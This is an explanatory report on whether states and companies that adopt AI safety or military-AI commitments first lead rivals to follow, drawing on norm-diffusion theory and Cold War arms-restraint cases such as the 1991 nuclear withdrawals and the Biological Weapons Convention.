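# Does adopting AI safety commitments first influence what rivals later commit to?

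## What would it mean for a rival to follow an AI commitment?

Governments and companies sometimes announce limits on what they will do with artificial intelligence (AI) before their competitors do, partly in the hope that the competitors will follow. The United States did this on 16 February 2023 with a State Department declaration on the responsible military use of AI. "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms," said Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, in Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). That November, the State Department announced that 45 countries had joined. Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that China was not among them, and that analysts thought Beijing preferred multilateral discussion to limits on its own military options.

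The two governments have nevertheless come to make statements that sound alike. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed more broadly that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

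It is unclear whether China followed the United States. Beijing may have accepted the American position while refusing to sign an American document. Both governments may have drawn on a common source, an earlier text that would explain the similarity without either having influenced the other. Chinese leaders may also have decided for themselves that a machine should not start a nuclear war. The influence may even have run the other way. In September 2026, Xi urged at the White House that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes much the same contrast between the two men in Shenzhen.

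### Commitments, first adopters, rivals and norms

A commitment is a public statement by a state or company that it will or will not do something with AI, whether or not the statement has legal force. Treaty obligations and sentences in press releases both count, but secret orders do not. Conduct does not count either, and a rule that an army publishes is still a commitment even if the army later breaks it.

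The first adopter of a commitment is the state or company that publishes it before its competitors do. The same country can therefore be the first adopter of a rule about testing and a late adopter of one about nuclear launch.

A rival is a strategic or commercial competitor of the first adopter, as distinct from an ally. Allies copy each other readily. In 2020 the Pentagon promised "deliberate steps" against unintended bias in its AI. NATO promised "proactive steps" in 2021, and in its 2023 declaration on military AI the United States asked all states to take "proactive steps" too. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, trace that paragraph of the declaration to the Pentagon principle and note how close it is to NATO's wording. Because Shawn Steene helped to develop the declaration, this is strong evidence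 of borrowing, but only among the United States and its allies, so it doesn't show whether China or Russia follow American commitments.

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor. A government can make a commitment alone, but a norm requires several governments to expect the same thing of each other. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) gives several reasons why states adopt norms voluntarily, including moral values, strategic advantage and a desire for stability. In a norm cascade, states join quickly because many others already have. The paper also describes "norm signalling", in which a state professes a norm to improve its reputation or gain entry to a discussion, without changing its behaviour. A rival's new commitment may therefore be real evidence that its statements were influenced, but poor evidence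 about its weapons.

### Same words, same signature, influence

Saying that a rival "followed" may mean that it used the same words in its own statements, signed the same document, or was influenced by the first adopter. Only influence is diffusion in the strict sense, where one actor's choice makes another actor more likely to make the same choice. Each of the three can occur without the other two.

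Take shared words. Diplomats in Geneva have spent years discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. In 2025 they argued over whether the description of these weapons should keep the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States all insisted that it should, and they pointed out that the word stands in the mandate and title of the group doing the work, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, recount. So Washington and Beijing had the same word and even the same argument for it, and neither needed to learn it from the other. The mandate is the common source. (Both had joined the consensus behind that mandate, so the example is not perfectly clean.)

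In February 2023, representatives of 57 governments, including the United States and China, agreed on a "call to action" about military AI at the summit in The Hague where the State Department unveiled its declaration. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the summit, according to a note in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). The two rivals accepted the same text at the same time, so neither went first. Endorsing it did not oblige China to use the same wording in Chinese policy documents, and China's refusal of the American declaration later that year makes it hard to read the endorsement as deference to Washington.

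Influence alone leaves the least evidence. A government might read a competitor's pledge to test every military AI system before use, worry about looking careless, and have its own lawyers write a testing rule in its own vocabulary. It would not sign or quote anything, but without the pledge it would not have written the rule. There is a possible real case from autumn 2026. If Xi's appeals for human control led Trump to the understanding that Bessent described, China influenced the United States without a joint document, and with the looser word "involved" in place of "control". Bessent's account is not enough to tell whether this happened, and American policy had required human judgment over the use of force since 2012, so Trump may have conceded nothing new.

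### Why the answer matters

American officials wanted other countries to follow. Steene and Jenks call the declaration a first step, and in Vergun (2023), *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, the Pentagon presented the United States as leading efforts to build strong norms. If going first leads rivals to follow, restraint is less of a burden than it seems, but otherwise the first adopter may bear that burden alone.

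Suppose, using invented figures, that a state that limits its military AI would lose 10 units of advantage if its rival ignored the limit and 2 units if the rival accepted it too. If the rival has an even chance of accepting after seeing the state commit, the expected loss is 6 units. If the rival had a 40 per cent chance of accepting anyway, for its own reasons, the expected loss would have been 6.8 units without the first state's example. The example therefore accounts for only 0.8 units of the drop from 10 to 6. In general, the example reduces the expected loss by (*p* − *q*)(*C* − *c*), where *C* is the loss if the rival ignores the limit, *c* is the loss if it accepts, *p* is the chance that it accepts after seeing the commitment, and *q* is the chance that it would have accepted regardless. A list of signatories gives some idea of *p*, but the case for committing first to influence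 a rival depends on the gap between *p* and *q*, and *q* is much harder to observe.

Many AI commitments require little sacrifice. The American fact sheet on the 2023 declaration, which Steene and Jenks reproduce, lists preserving states' ability to develop and use military AI among its goals. An army that tests its systems rigorously gets systems that work, whatever its rivals do. Committing alone is most dangerous when a state gives up something whose absence a rival could exploit, such as a whole class of weapon. A company faces a similar commercial risk if it delays a product for safety reasons while a competitor releases one.

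### Where commitments appear

States meet in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with 128 parties (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Informal meetings began in 2014, and a group of government experts has led the work since 2017. The group's mandate for 2024–26 was to formulate "by consensus" the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a draft in 2024, which is called the "rolling text" because he has revised it repeatedly.

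Under consensus, any one state can block a decision. By the middle of the convention's review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russia would not accept the verb "negotiate". On 21 November the text became a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

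The consensus rule also limits what a shared phrase can prove. Wording stays in the text if nobody vetoes it, so its presence doesn't show that every government chose it. Campaigners and many states ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons, while the Pentagon's 2012 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The chair's compromise in the rolling text is "context-appropriate human control and judgment". A government can accept that phrase only because it includes "control", or only because it includes "judgment".

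The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in the Netherlands in 2023, South Korea in 2024 and Spain in 2026. Each produced an unenforceable document that governments could choose to endorse. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, say these documents typically contain common-sense commitments, such as using AI in line with the laws of war. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 text. The United States launched its Political Declaration at the first summit, but that is a separate document with its own list of endorsers.

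Every member of the United Nations can vote on General Assembly resolutions, which pass by majority and do not bind states. They are useful as evidence because the recorded votes show when a government changed its position. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and against its successor in December 2025. Bruun and colleagues report that the successor passed by 164 votes to 6, with Russia also opposed and China abstaining.

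**Leaders' readouts.** A readout is a government's published summary of a diplomatic meeting. Each side writes its own and chooses what to stress, so a point that appears in both carries more weight than a point in one. In 2024, China's readout echoed the American one on nuclear weapons, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The two sides stressed different points after the September 2026 talks. In China's readout, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The White House announced that both leaders would now call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen came in a television interview, which is weaker evidence than a readout. He referred both to "any military decisions" and to only "major" military operations, which are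 very different promises.

In a company safety framework, an AI developer explains which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Each company writes its own framework and can change it without anyone else's agreement. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute cites the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in its yearbook chapter on the events of 2024.

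### The main documents, 2012 to November 2026

| Date | Document | Author or forum |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems | Pentagon |
| Dec 2016 | Decision to create the expert group on autonomous weapons | Geneva talks |
| Nov 2019 | Guiding principles on autonomous weapons | Geneva talks |
| Feb 2020 | Ethical principles for AI | Pentagon |
| Oct 2021 | Principles of responsible use of AI in defence | NATO |
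| Dec 2021 | Position paper on regulating military AI | China |
| Oct 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review, with a pledge to keep humans in launch decisions | Pentagon |
| Jan 2023 | Updated Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon |
| Feb 2023 | Political Declaration, first version | US State Department |
| Feb 2023 | Call to Action | REAIM summit, The Hague |
| Sep 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic |
| Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China |
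| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | AI Safety Summit, United Kingdom |
| Nov 2023 | Political Declaration, revised version | US State Department |
| Dec 2023 | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI |
| Dec 2023 | Resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons | General Assembly |
| 2024 | Rolling text, first version | Geneva talks |
| May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | AI companies at the Seoul summit |
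| Sep 2024 | Blueprint for Action | REAIM summit, Seoul |
| Nov 2024 | Readouts of the Biden–Xi meeting in Lima | United States and China |
| Dec 2024 | Resolutions 79/62 on autonomous weapons and 79/239 on military AI | General Assembly |
| Feb 2025 | Paris Declaration on human control in AI-enabled weapons | AI Action Summit |
| Dec 2025 | Resolutions 80/57 on autonomous weapons and 80/58 on military AI | General Assembly |
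| Feb 2026 | Pathways to Action | REAIM summit, A Coruña |
| Sep 2026 | Expert group's report on autonomous weapons | Geneva talks |
| Sep 2026 | Readouts of the Trump–Xi meeting in Washington | United States and China |
| 20 Nov 2026 | Bessent's account of the Trump–Xi understanding on military AI | US Treasury Secretary |
| 21 Nov 2026 | Decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Geneva talks |

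## Why might a first adopter change what a rival says?

Researchers have proposed several ways one side's commitment could make a rival more likely to accept the same limit. Most of them studied other subjects, such as votes for women, landmines and diplomacy in Southeast Asia, so applying their theories to AI takes some inference.

### The life cycle of a norm

Much of the later work starts from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998). The paper describes three stages of a norm's development (emergence, cascade and internalisation) and argues that different people and motives drive each one.

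A norm emerges when "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about proper behaviour, persuade some governments to adopt it. After seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, Henry Dunant helped to found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work through and a way of describing the problem that makes accepted behaviour look wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink find these entrepreneurs' motives hard to explain without empathy, altruism or belief in the cause. Governments at this stage respond mostly to pressure at home. Before 1930, women won the vote only in countries whose own suffrage organisations had pushed hard for it.

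In the cascade, other governments join much faster, often without a domestic campaign. Twenty states accepted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. States that have already adopted the norm praise those that join and criticise those that don't, while campaigners and international organisations watch for violations. Governments give in to this pressure because they want to belong, their leaders want others to think well of them, and foreign approval helps them at home, where citizens compare their government with others.

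The final stage is internalisation, when people follow the norm without debating it. Habit contributes to this, but professional training contributes more. For example, few people now argue about whether armies should spare medical staff, and soldiers learn the rule as part of learning their job.

Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade at about one third of all states. By May 1997, 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and by their count 124 had accepted the treaty that December. They offer the threshold as a tentative hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody had explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it. Reaching one third of today's 193 UN members would take 65 states, and 45 had joined the American declaration by November 2023.

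Counting the states that support a norm is also too simple, because some states matter more than others. A "critical state" is one whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose. Britain and France produced landmines, so their decision to support the ban in 1997 mattered more than the same decision by a country that had never made or used them. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. The United States, China and Russia are all critical to any norm about military AI, because the norm would fail its purpose without them.

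But a norm can spread without the support of every critical state. The United States refused to join the landmine treaty, and the cascade happened anyway. Petrova, who studied that treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, argues that norms can even take off *because* great powers oppose them. A first adopter could therefore start a successful norm without persuading the rival it hoped to influence.

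The life-cycle account has two more implications for rivals. First, peer pressure works on a government that wants to belong to the group applying it. Beijing has little reason to want to be seen as a liberal democracy, though it may well want to be seen as a responsible power. Second, the first adopter's influence may be indirect. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote ten to twenty years before Britain and the United States did. A great power that joins late may be responding mainly to the number of countries that have already joined, rather than to the first one.

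Some norms also spread more easily than others. Finnemore and Sikkink report arguments that clear and specific norms are more likely to spread, as are norms against bodily harm to innocent people when the causal chain is short. A weapon that kills a bystander without anyone having chosen the target causes that kind of harm. A promise of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is much less clear, and a rule about software testing is unlikely to prompt public protests.

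### Learning, competition, coercion and emulation

The life cycle is mostly a theory about large groups of states. Research on policy diffusion addresses more directly how one government's choice affects another's. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction* to a 2006 symposium on the spread of liberal policies names four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Gilardi's review *Transnational diffusion* sorts the research the same way.

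One government learns from another when it sees how a policy worked there and revises its own estimate of the policy's effects. If the American military tested its AI strictly for several years and had fewer accidents, Chinese planners could conclude that strict testing works, whatever they thought of the United States. But they would need to see the results, and armies tend to hide their accidents. They could also learn almost nothing from a declaration published last month, because there would be few results yet.

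Competition leads governments and companies to copy a policy when they would otherwise lose something to rivals that have it. An AI developer without a published safety framework might lose cautious business customers to competitors that have one. Between armies, competition spreads weapons more often than limits on them, because one side can exploit the other's restraint. A limit would spread through competition only if accepting it brought some advantage, for instance if third countries preferred to buy arms from the more careful supplier.

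A powerful state can coerce others by making them worse off if they refuse. Finnemore and Sikkink note that organisations such as the World Bank have leverage over weak states, but campaigners have to persuade powerful ones. The United States can pressure a small ally to sign a declaration, but it can't easily do this to China or Russia. Between rivals, coercion would probably look like a bargain, such as a limit on military AI in return for access to advanced chips.

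Emulation means copying a policy because respected states have it, without much evidence that it works, and it is the mechanism most likely to reproduce the first adopter's exact words. But it depends on respect, and rivals often don't respect each other. A government that would never be seen to emulate its main adversary might still emulate a large majority at the United Nations.

More than one of these mechanisms can operate at once, and a rival's signature does not show which was at work, if any.

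### Adopters who rewrite the norm

Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread* (2004), objects that accounts like Finnemore and Sikkink's treat later adopters as pupils. In his view, these adopters play a large part in the process by reshaping foreign ideas to fit what they already believe, which he calls localisation. The concept comes from historians of Southeast Asia, who found that the region's rulers had sought out Indian ideas about kingship because these strengthened their own authority. The rulers dropped whatever threatened existing institutions and kept their older beliefs about a leader's spiritual power.

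Localisation usually begins with resistance. It progresses when some local figures see that the foreign idea could support existing institutions without replacing them. These insiders must have independent standing and not look like agents of foreigners. They attach the idea to an existing local norm ("grafting") and cut away the parts that don't fit ("pruning"). If this works, the local tradition gains prestige from its association with the foreign idea.

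Acharya tests this on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which faced two foreign-inspired proposals in the 1990s. "Cooperative security", which had roots in Cold War Europe, led members to hold formal security talks and take a central role in a new security institution for the wider Asia-Pacific. "Flexible engagement", which would have loosened their rule against interfering in one another's internal affairs, mostly failed and produced only some weak policy instruments. Members could use the first idea to strengthen ASEAN, while the second weakened one of its core principles.

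One of his examples involves actual rivals. During the Cold War, some Soviet defence specialists took up "non-provocative defence", the idea that a state should arm itself in ways that don't threaten attack. They presented it as the revival of a defensive tradition in Soviet history, so that critics at home couldn't accuse them of borrowing from the West. A search of Soviet texts for Western phrases might have missed the influence.

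A Chinese or Russian document could likewise draw heavily on an American one but share few words with it. But if matching words count as influence and different words count as localised influence, no document could count against the theory. To show localisation, a researcher needs other evidence, such as signs that officials worked with the foreign text or that an idea had no earlier local source.

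### Restraint between adversaries

Rivals can also exchange restraint without admiring each other or agreeing about what is right. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for this, graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A state announces that it intends to lower tension, then takes a small step that it described in advance and the other side can check. It invites a response but doesn't make the step conditional on one, and the rival may choose a different concession in return. If the rival responds well, the next step can be larger. The state persists for a while even if the rival doesn't respond, and it always keeps enough force to deter an attack.

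Osgood wanted a series of steps because a single concession could easily be a trick. A government that repeatedly does what it said it would do is harder to dismiss. Cold War leaders later tested the idea in practice.

The American declaration on military AI is not much like a step in Osgood's GRIT. The United States asked other states to endorse its own text, whereas Osgood would have let them respond in their own way. A rival could also verify little of it, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not whether an operator has ten seconds or ten minutes to stop a weapon from firing.

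The theory of costly signals, which the economist Michael Spence developed in 1973 for job applicants, offers one explanation of why a rival might believe one promise and ignore another. Suppose that a government knows whether it means its promise and the rival does not. If sincere and insincere governments would both make the promise, the rival learns nothing from it. The promise is informative when an insincere government would lose more by making it than it would gain from being believed. It fully separates sincere from insincere governments when *k*ₛ < *B* < *k*ᵢ, where *B* is what the rival's belief is worth to the government, and *k*ₛ and *k*ᵢ are what a sincere and an insincere government would lose by making the promise.

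Real signals are rarely this clean, but they can still shift a rival's estimate. Say the rival starts by thinking there is an even chance that the sender is sincere. If sincere governments always make the promise and insincere ones make it one time in five, the rival should raise its estimate to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 per cent. If insincere governments always make it too, the estimate stays at 50. (The figures are invented.)

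In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a signal costly. It can sink costs by giving something up at the outset, such as by scrapping a working weapon. It can also tie its hands by exposing itself to a penalty if it later goes back on its word, such as by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. Many AI commitments require developers to give up little at the outset and expose them to little penalty for breaking their word.

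A costly signal is more convincing when it exposes its maker to a larger loss, but the maker is then hurt more if the rival takes advantage. In the earlier invented example, the state's expected loss was 6 units at even odds. Suppose a more convincing promise raised the loss if the rival ignored it from 10 to 14, and left the loss if the rival accepted at 2. The rival's chance of accepting would then have to rise above two thirds for the state's expected loss to fall below 6.

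### Reasons to expect no following

A rival may believe the first adopter's promise and still refuse to match it, because it cares about who gains more. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, expressed this in 1988 as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *U* is a state's overall benefit from an agreement, *V* is what it gains, *W* is what its partner gains, and *k* is how much it cares about the difference. Suppose a testing rule would be worth 3 units to China in avoided accidents and 5 to the United States. If *k* is 2, China's overall benefit is 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1, so it stays out of an arrangement that would have made it safer. The value of *k* may be close to zero between allies and should be highest between states that think they might fight each other.

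A draft paper, *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), models two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers both. In each period, a state can build the technology or wait to understand it better, and the state that is behind may catch up by chance. The model varies how much each side knows, how much safety reduces performance, and how hostile the two states are. In such a race, promising to be careful partly means promising to wait, which is hard to do when the other side is close behind.

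Distrust of the first adopter is another obstacle. In 1986 the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger asked American passers-by about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Of those told that President Reagan had proposed it, 90 per cent thought it even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 44 per cent of those told that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Arms negotiators may react differently from passers-by, but the result suggests that a proposal can lose support simply because of who made it. If so, putting a country's name on a commitment may make it harder for a rival to accept.

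Some governments go further than declining and defend the existing rules. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, calls them "norm antipreneurs" and complains that scholars had mostly studied norms that succeeded. Antipreneurs can deny that the current rules cause any problem. If that fails, they can criticize the proposed replacement, which has no track record. They can also stop a new norm from gaining precedents, or use a veto to keep it out of an institution.

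Bloomfield's whaling example shows how much the starting position matters. Opponents of whaling brought enough new members into the International Whaling Commission to pass a moratorium in 1982, which took a three-quarters majority. Now the whaling states are the ones who need three quarters. With 89 members split about evenly, they would have to recruit roughly 90 more supporters while their opponents recruited none. (Bloomfield puts the figure at about 45, but that would bring them only to two thirds.)

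Opponents of a treaty already have a veto in the Geneva talks. The established order there is the existing law of war, and a government that calls it sufficient has an easier case to make. Bloomfield also describes "creative resisters", who concede a little to protect the rest. A rival might therefore publish a mild pledge on AI because it fears a strict treaty. Campaigners would have influenced the rival's words, but not in the way they had hoped.

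Distrust and resistance can reinforce each other. In 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and many supporters of the "responsibility to protect" saw this as a decisive precedent for their norm. The intervention ended with the fall of Muammar Gaddafi's government. More than a dozen states accused NATO of abusing the norm, and Bloomfield links the lack of a similar intervention in Syria largely to events in Libya. Russia and China, already sceptical, had a new reason to think that a humanitarian principle could be used as cover for other aims.

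A rival may also wait because it cannot tell who is ahead. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, argues that secrecy explains why states usually negotiate limits on weapons that at least one of them already has, even though it would be easier to give up something nobody has built. A state that leads in a technology hides its work so that others cannot copy it. But when all states are secretive, they struggle to judge their relative progress. By the time the leader discovers that others are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use, and the leader can end up in a competition it cannot win.

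In Canfil's model, early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted state that suspects its lead will be short. He supports the argument with two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and with data on anticipatory agreements since 1850. He returned to the subject in *The Opacity Trap: Why States Wait to Govern Emerging Technologies* (2026). If he is right, a rival that sees a technological leader propose restraint may suspect the leader is worried about its position and decide to keep developing the technology.

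Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cited the 2026 article the same year to support the point that states want to stay flexible while a technology is new. It accepted that such obstacles to agreement are real but called them "frequently overstated". Armies absorb AI much more slowly than companies improve it, so an agreement reached now could remain relevant for years. Because AI has commercial origins, some of the standards and tests for it are already public. That helps with rules about testing, but less with judging how far a rival's secret military projects have got, which is the uncertainty Canfil's argument depends on.

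### Norms that come from military practice

All these theories start from norms that somebody states and others can accept or reject. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that norms also come from what armies do. As engineers design weapons and soldiers train with them, they settle on a working standard of what is acceptable, usually out of public view. Bode and Huelss distinguish "fundamental" norms, about what is morally right, from "procedural" norms, about what works efficiently. A procedural norm can gradually change what a fundamental one means. For example, everyone may still agree that humans must control the use of force, even as "control" comes to mean only that an operator has a few seconds to cancel.

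In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) think weaker human control is already becoming a standard in air defence, although no government has announced it as one. They say that to exercise meaningful control, operators need to understand how the system reaches its decisions, know what is going on around it and be able to question its recommendations. Drawing on detailed studies of air defence systems, they conclude that operators often cannot do these things, and that their role has become both smaller and more complicated.

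Bode and colleagues then compare China, Russia and the United States, which took different positions at the Geneva talks. China gave qualified support to a legal ban but defined autonomous weapons narrowly, Russia rejected any binding rules as premature and unnecessary, and the United States stressed the humanitarian benefits that autonomy might bring. Yet all three were sceptical of global regulation and interested in testing and using such weapons, and Bode and colleagues argue that this development work had damaged the talks' chances of producing rules. They suggest that other states could agree on rules outside the Geneva talks, without these three.

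On this view, a state influences its rivals by fielding a weapon first rather than by making a commitment. Its rivals then build similar weapons, whatever any of them has declared. But similar practice, like similar wording, does not prove influence. Fast missiles leave every air defence crew short of time, so armies could adopt similar practices without copying anyone. Rivals may also be unable to see the practice they are supposed to follow. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control, while the manufacturer's chief executive maintained that the drone cannot attack unless an operator pushes a button.

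Scholars disagree about what a norm is. Finnemore and Sikkink define norms separately from behaviour, since otherwise a norm could not help to explain behaviour. They look for evidence of norms in the justifications that states and others give for their actions. For example, when the United States explained why it needed to keep landmines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, even while departing from it. Bode and Huelss would reply that the most important changes may never need a public justification, because nobody outside the armed forces notices them.

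### What each theory predicts

Some of these predictions are extensions to AI that the original authors did not make.

| Theory | Who adopts? | When? | In whose words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm cascade | States that want the approval of those already in; hostile great powers may stay out | Slowly until about a third of states have joined, then quickly | Those of the shared text |
| Learning | Anyone who can see the results | After the first adopter has a record to examine | The later adopter's |
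| Competition | States or companies that would lose customers or allies | Once competitors gain from the commitment | Whatever customers or allies recognise |
| Coercion | Mostly weaker states | When the threat or reward arrives | The stronger state's |
| Emulation | States that respect the first adopter | After prestigious states have adopted | The first adopter's, nearly unchanged |
| Localisation | States with credible insiders who can make the norm fit | After a period of resistance | The later adopter's, with borrowed parts |
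| Antipreneurs | Few opponents, though some may concede a weaker version | When a crisis or growing pressure weakens the existing order | Those of the existing rules |
| Graduated reciprocity | The rival that the gesture addresses | Soon after a visible step, then by turns | The rival's, possibly with a different concession |
| Costly signals | Rivals that can see what the promise costs | Once the cost is clear | No prediction |
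| Fear of relative loss | Rivals that expect to gain at least as much as the first adopter | When neither side expects the limit to favour the other | No prediction |
| Distrust of the sender | Third parties before rivals | After someone neutral takes up the proposal | The neutral party's |
| Waiting while technology is opaque | Leaders that expect to lose their lead | Usually after the technology has emerged | No prediction |
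| Norms from practice | Armies with similar weapons | As they build and use them | Nobody's; declarations may say something else |

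## Have rivals followed when one power restrained itself first?

States have given up weapons or weapons tests in the hope that a rival would do the same. In six cases between 1964 and 2022, rivals' responses ranged from near-complete imitation within days to open refusal.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He planned to do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but also listed the steps he wanted it to take. Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October.

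*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) lists the promises Bush and Gorbachev made, which match closely. Each promised to put naval weapons into central storage, take bombers off alert, cancel a new short-range missile for those bombers and place strategic forces under a single command. Gorbachev added some offers, including a one-year halt to nuclear tests, and did not take up some of Bush's requests. Bush announced more cuts on 28 January 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, followed with his own the next day. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018).

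This is the best evidence of influence in any of the six cases, because Moscow is unlikely to have independently chosen the same measures in the same week. The response also wasn't automatic, since Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded that many senior officials doubted the American offer and needed persuading.

But the National Security Archive (2016), which publishes declassified documents, found that Bush's initiatives included proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Gorbachev may have wanted such cuts all along and lacked a willing partner. He also needed the money, and a Soviet official estimated that month that the new measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Bush acted partly because a failed coup in August had made him worry about who controlled Soviet warheads. The two sides never turned the cuts to short-range weapons into a binding agreement.

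### The test moratorium of 1985

Gorbachev had gone first six years earlier, with much less success. On 29 July 1985, he announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August until the new year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He renewed the halt several times and kept to it until an American test in February 1987. By then the United States had carried out more than 20 tests since the halt began.

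American officials had several reasons for refusing. In a statement of 19 December 1985, the White House recalled that the Soviet Union had broken an earlier moratorium with some 40 explosions (Reagan Library, 1985). Some officials also suspected that Moscow had rushed through extra tests before stopping, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests". The United States was building new nuclear weapons, so a halt would have set it back more. The suspicion that Moscow wanted to slow American programmes had some basis, since a Soviet paper for the 1986 Reykjavik summit discussed how test limits could hold back American space weapons.

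Gorbachev then tried to make the offer more credible. On 5 December 1985 he wrote that American inspectors could visit if both sides stopped testing, and Time reported that the administration "suddenly" began listening. But before the end of the month, Reagan had concluded that the United States would have to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

Reagan invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. This looks like the kind of alternative concession that Osgood's theory allows for, but Reagan had already proposed exchanging visits to test sites in September 1984, before the Soviet moratorium began, so the moratorium can't have given him the idea. It probably did help revive talks about testing. The two sides held six expert meetings between July 1986 and July 1987, measured each other's explosions in 1988, and in 1990 ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited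 the size of tests.

Even the Soviet move may have been an American idea. In April 1985 the Soviet ambassador delivered a reply to the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, about a halt to nuclear tests starting on 6 August, the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing. A retired admiral at the centre called the wording "troublesome" because it left unclear whether the halt depended on other countries joining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*.

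The United States stopped testing in 1992, seven years after the first Soviet moratorium and one year after the second. Bidgood and Revill cite the physicist Frank von Hippel, who says that Gorbachev's October 1991 moratorium and Yeltsin's extension of it prompted members of both parties in Congress to introduce a bill. Bush signed the resulting law on 2 October 1992, although he objected to its limits on testing. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and the American build-up was over, so the Soviet example was only one of several reasons to stop. It also worked mainly through Congress, against the president's wishes. The American halt has lasted, but the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* notes that President Trump has threatened to resume tests after accusations that China and Russia conducted very small ones.

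### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate, and limited American research to defences such as vaccines. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) also backed a British draft treaty and said he hoped "that other nations will follow suit".

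In autumn 1969, before Nixon spoke, the Soviet Union had proposed to the UN General Assembly a single treaty banning both chemical and biological weapons. American diplomats saw signs in August 1970 that the Soviet position was changing. By the end of March 1971, sixteen months after Nixon's speech, the Soviet Union had submitted a draft that covered only biological and toxin weapons. The American and Soviet governments published identical drafts on 5 August 1971, and the signing ceremony for the Biological Weapons Convention took place on 10 April 1972 (Nixon Library, 2023).

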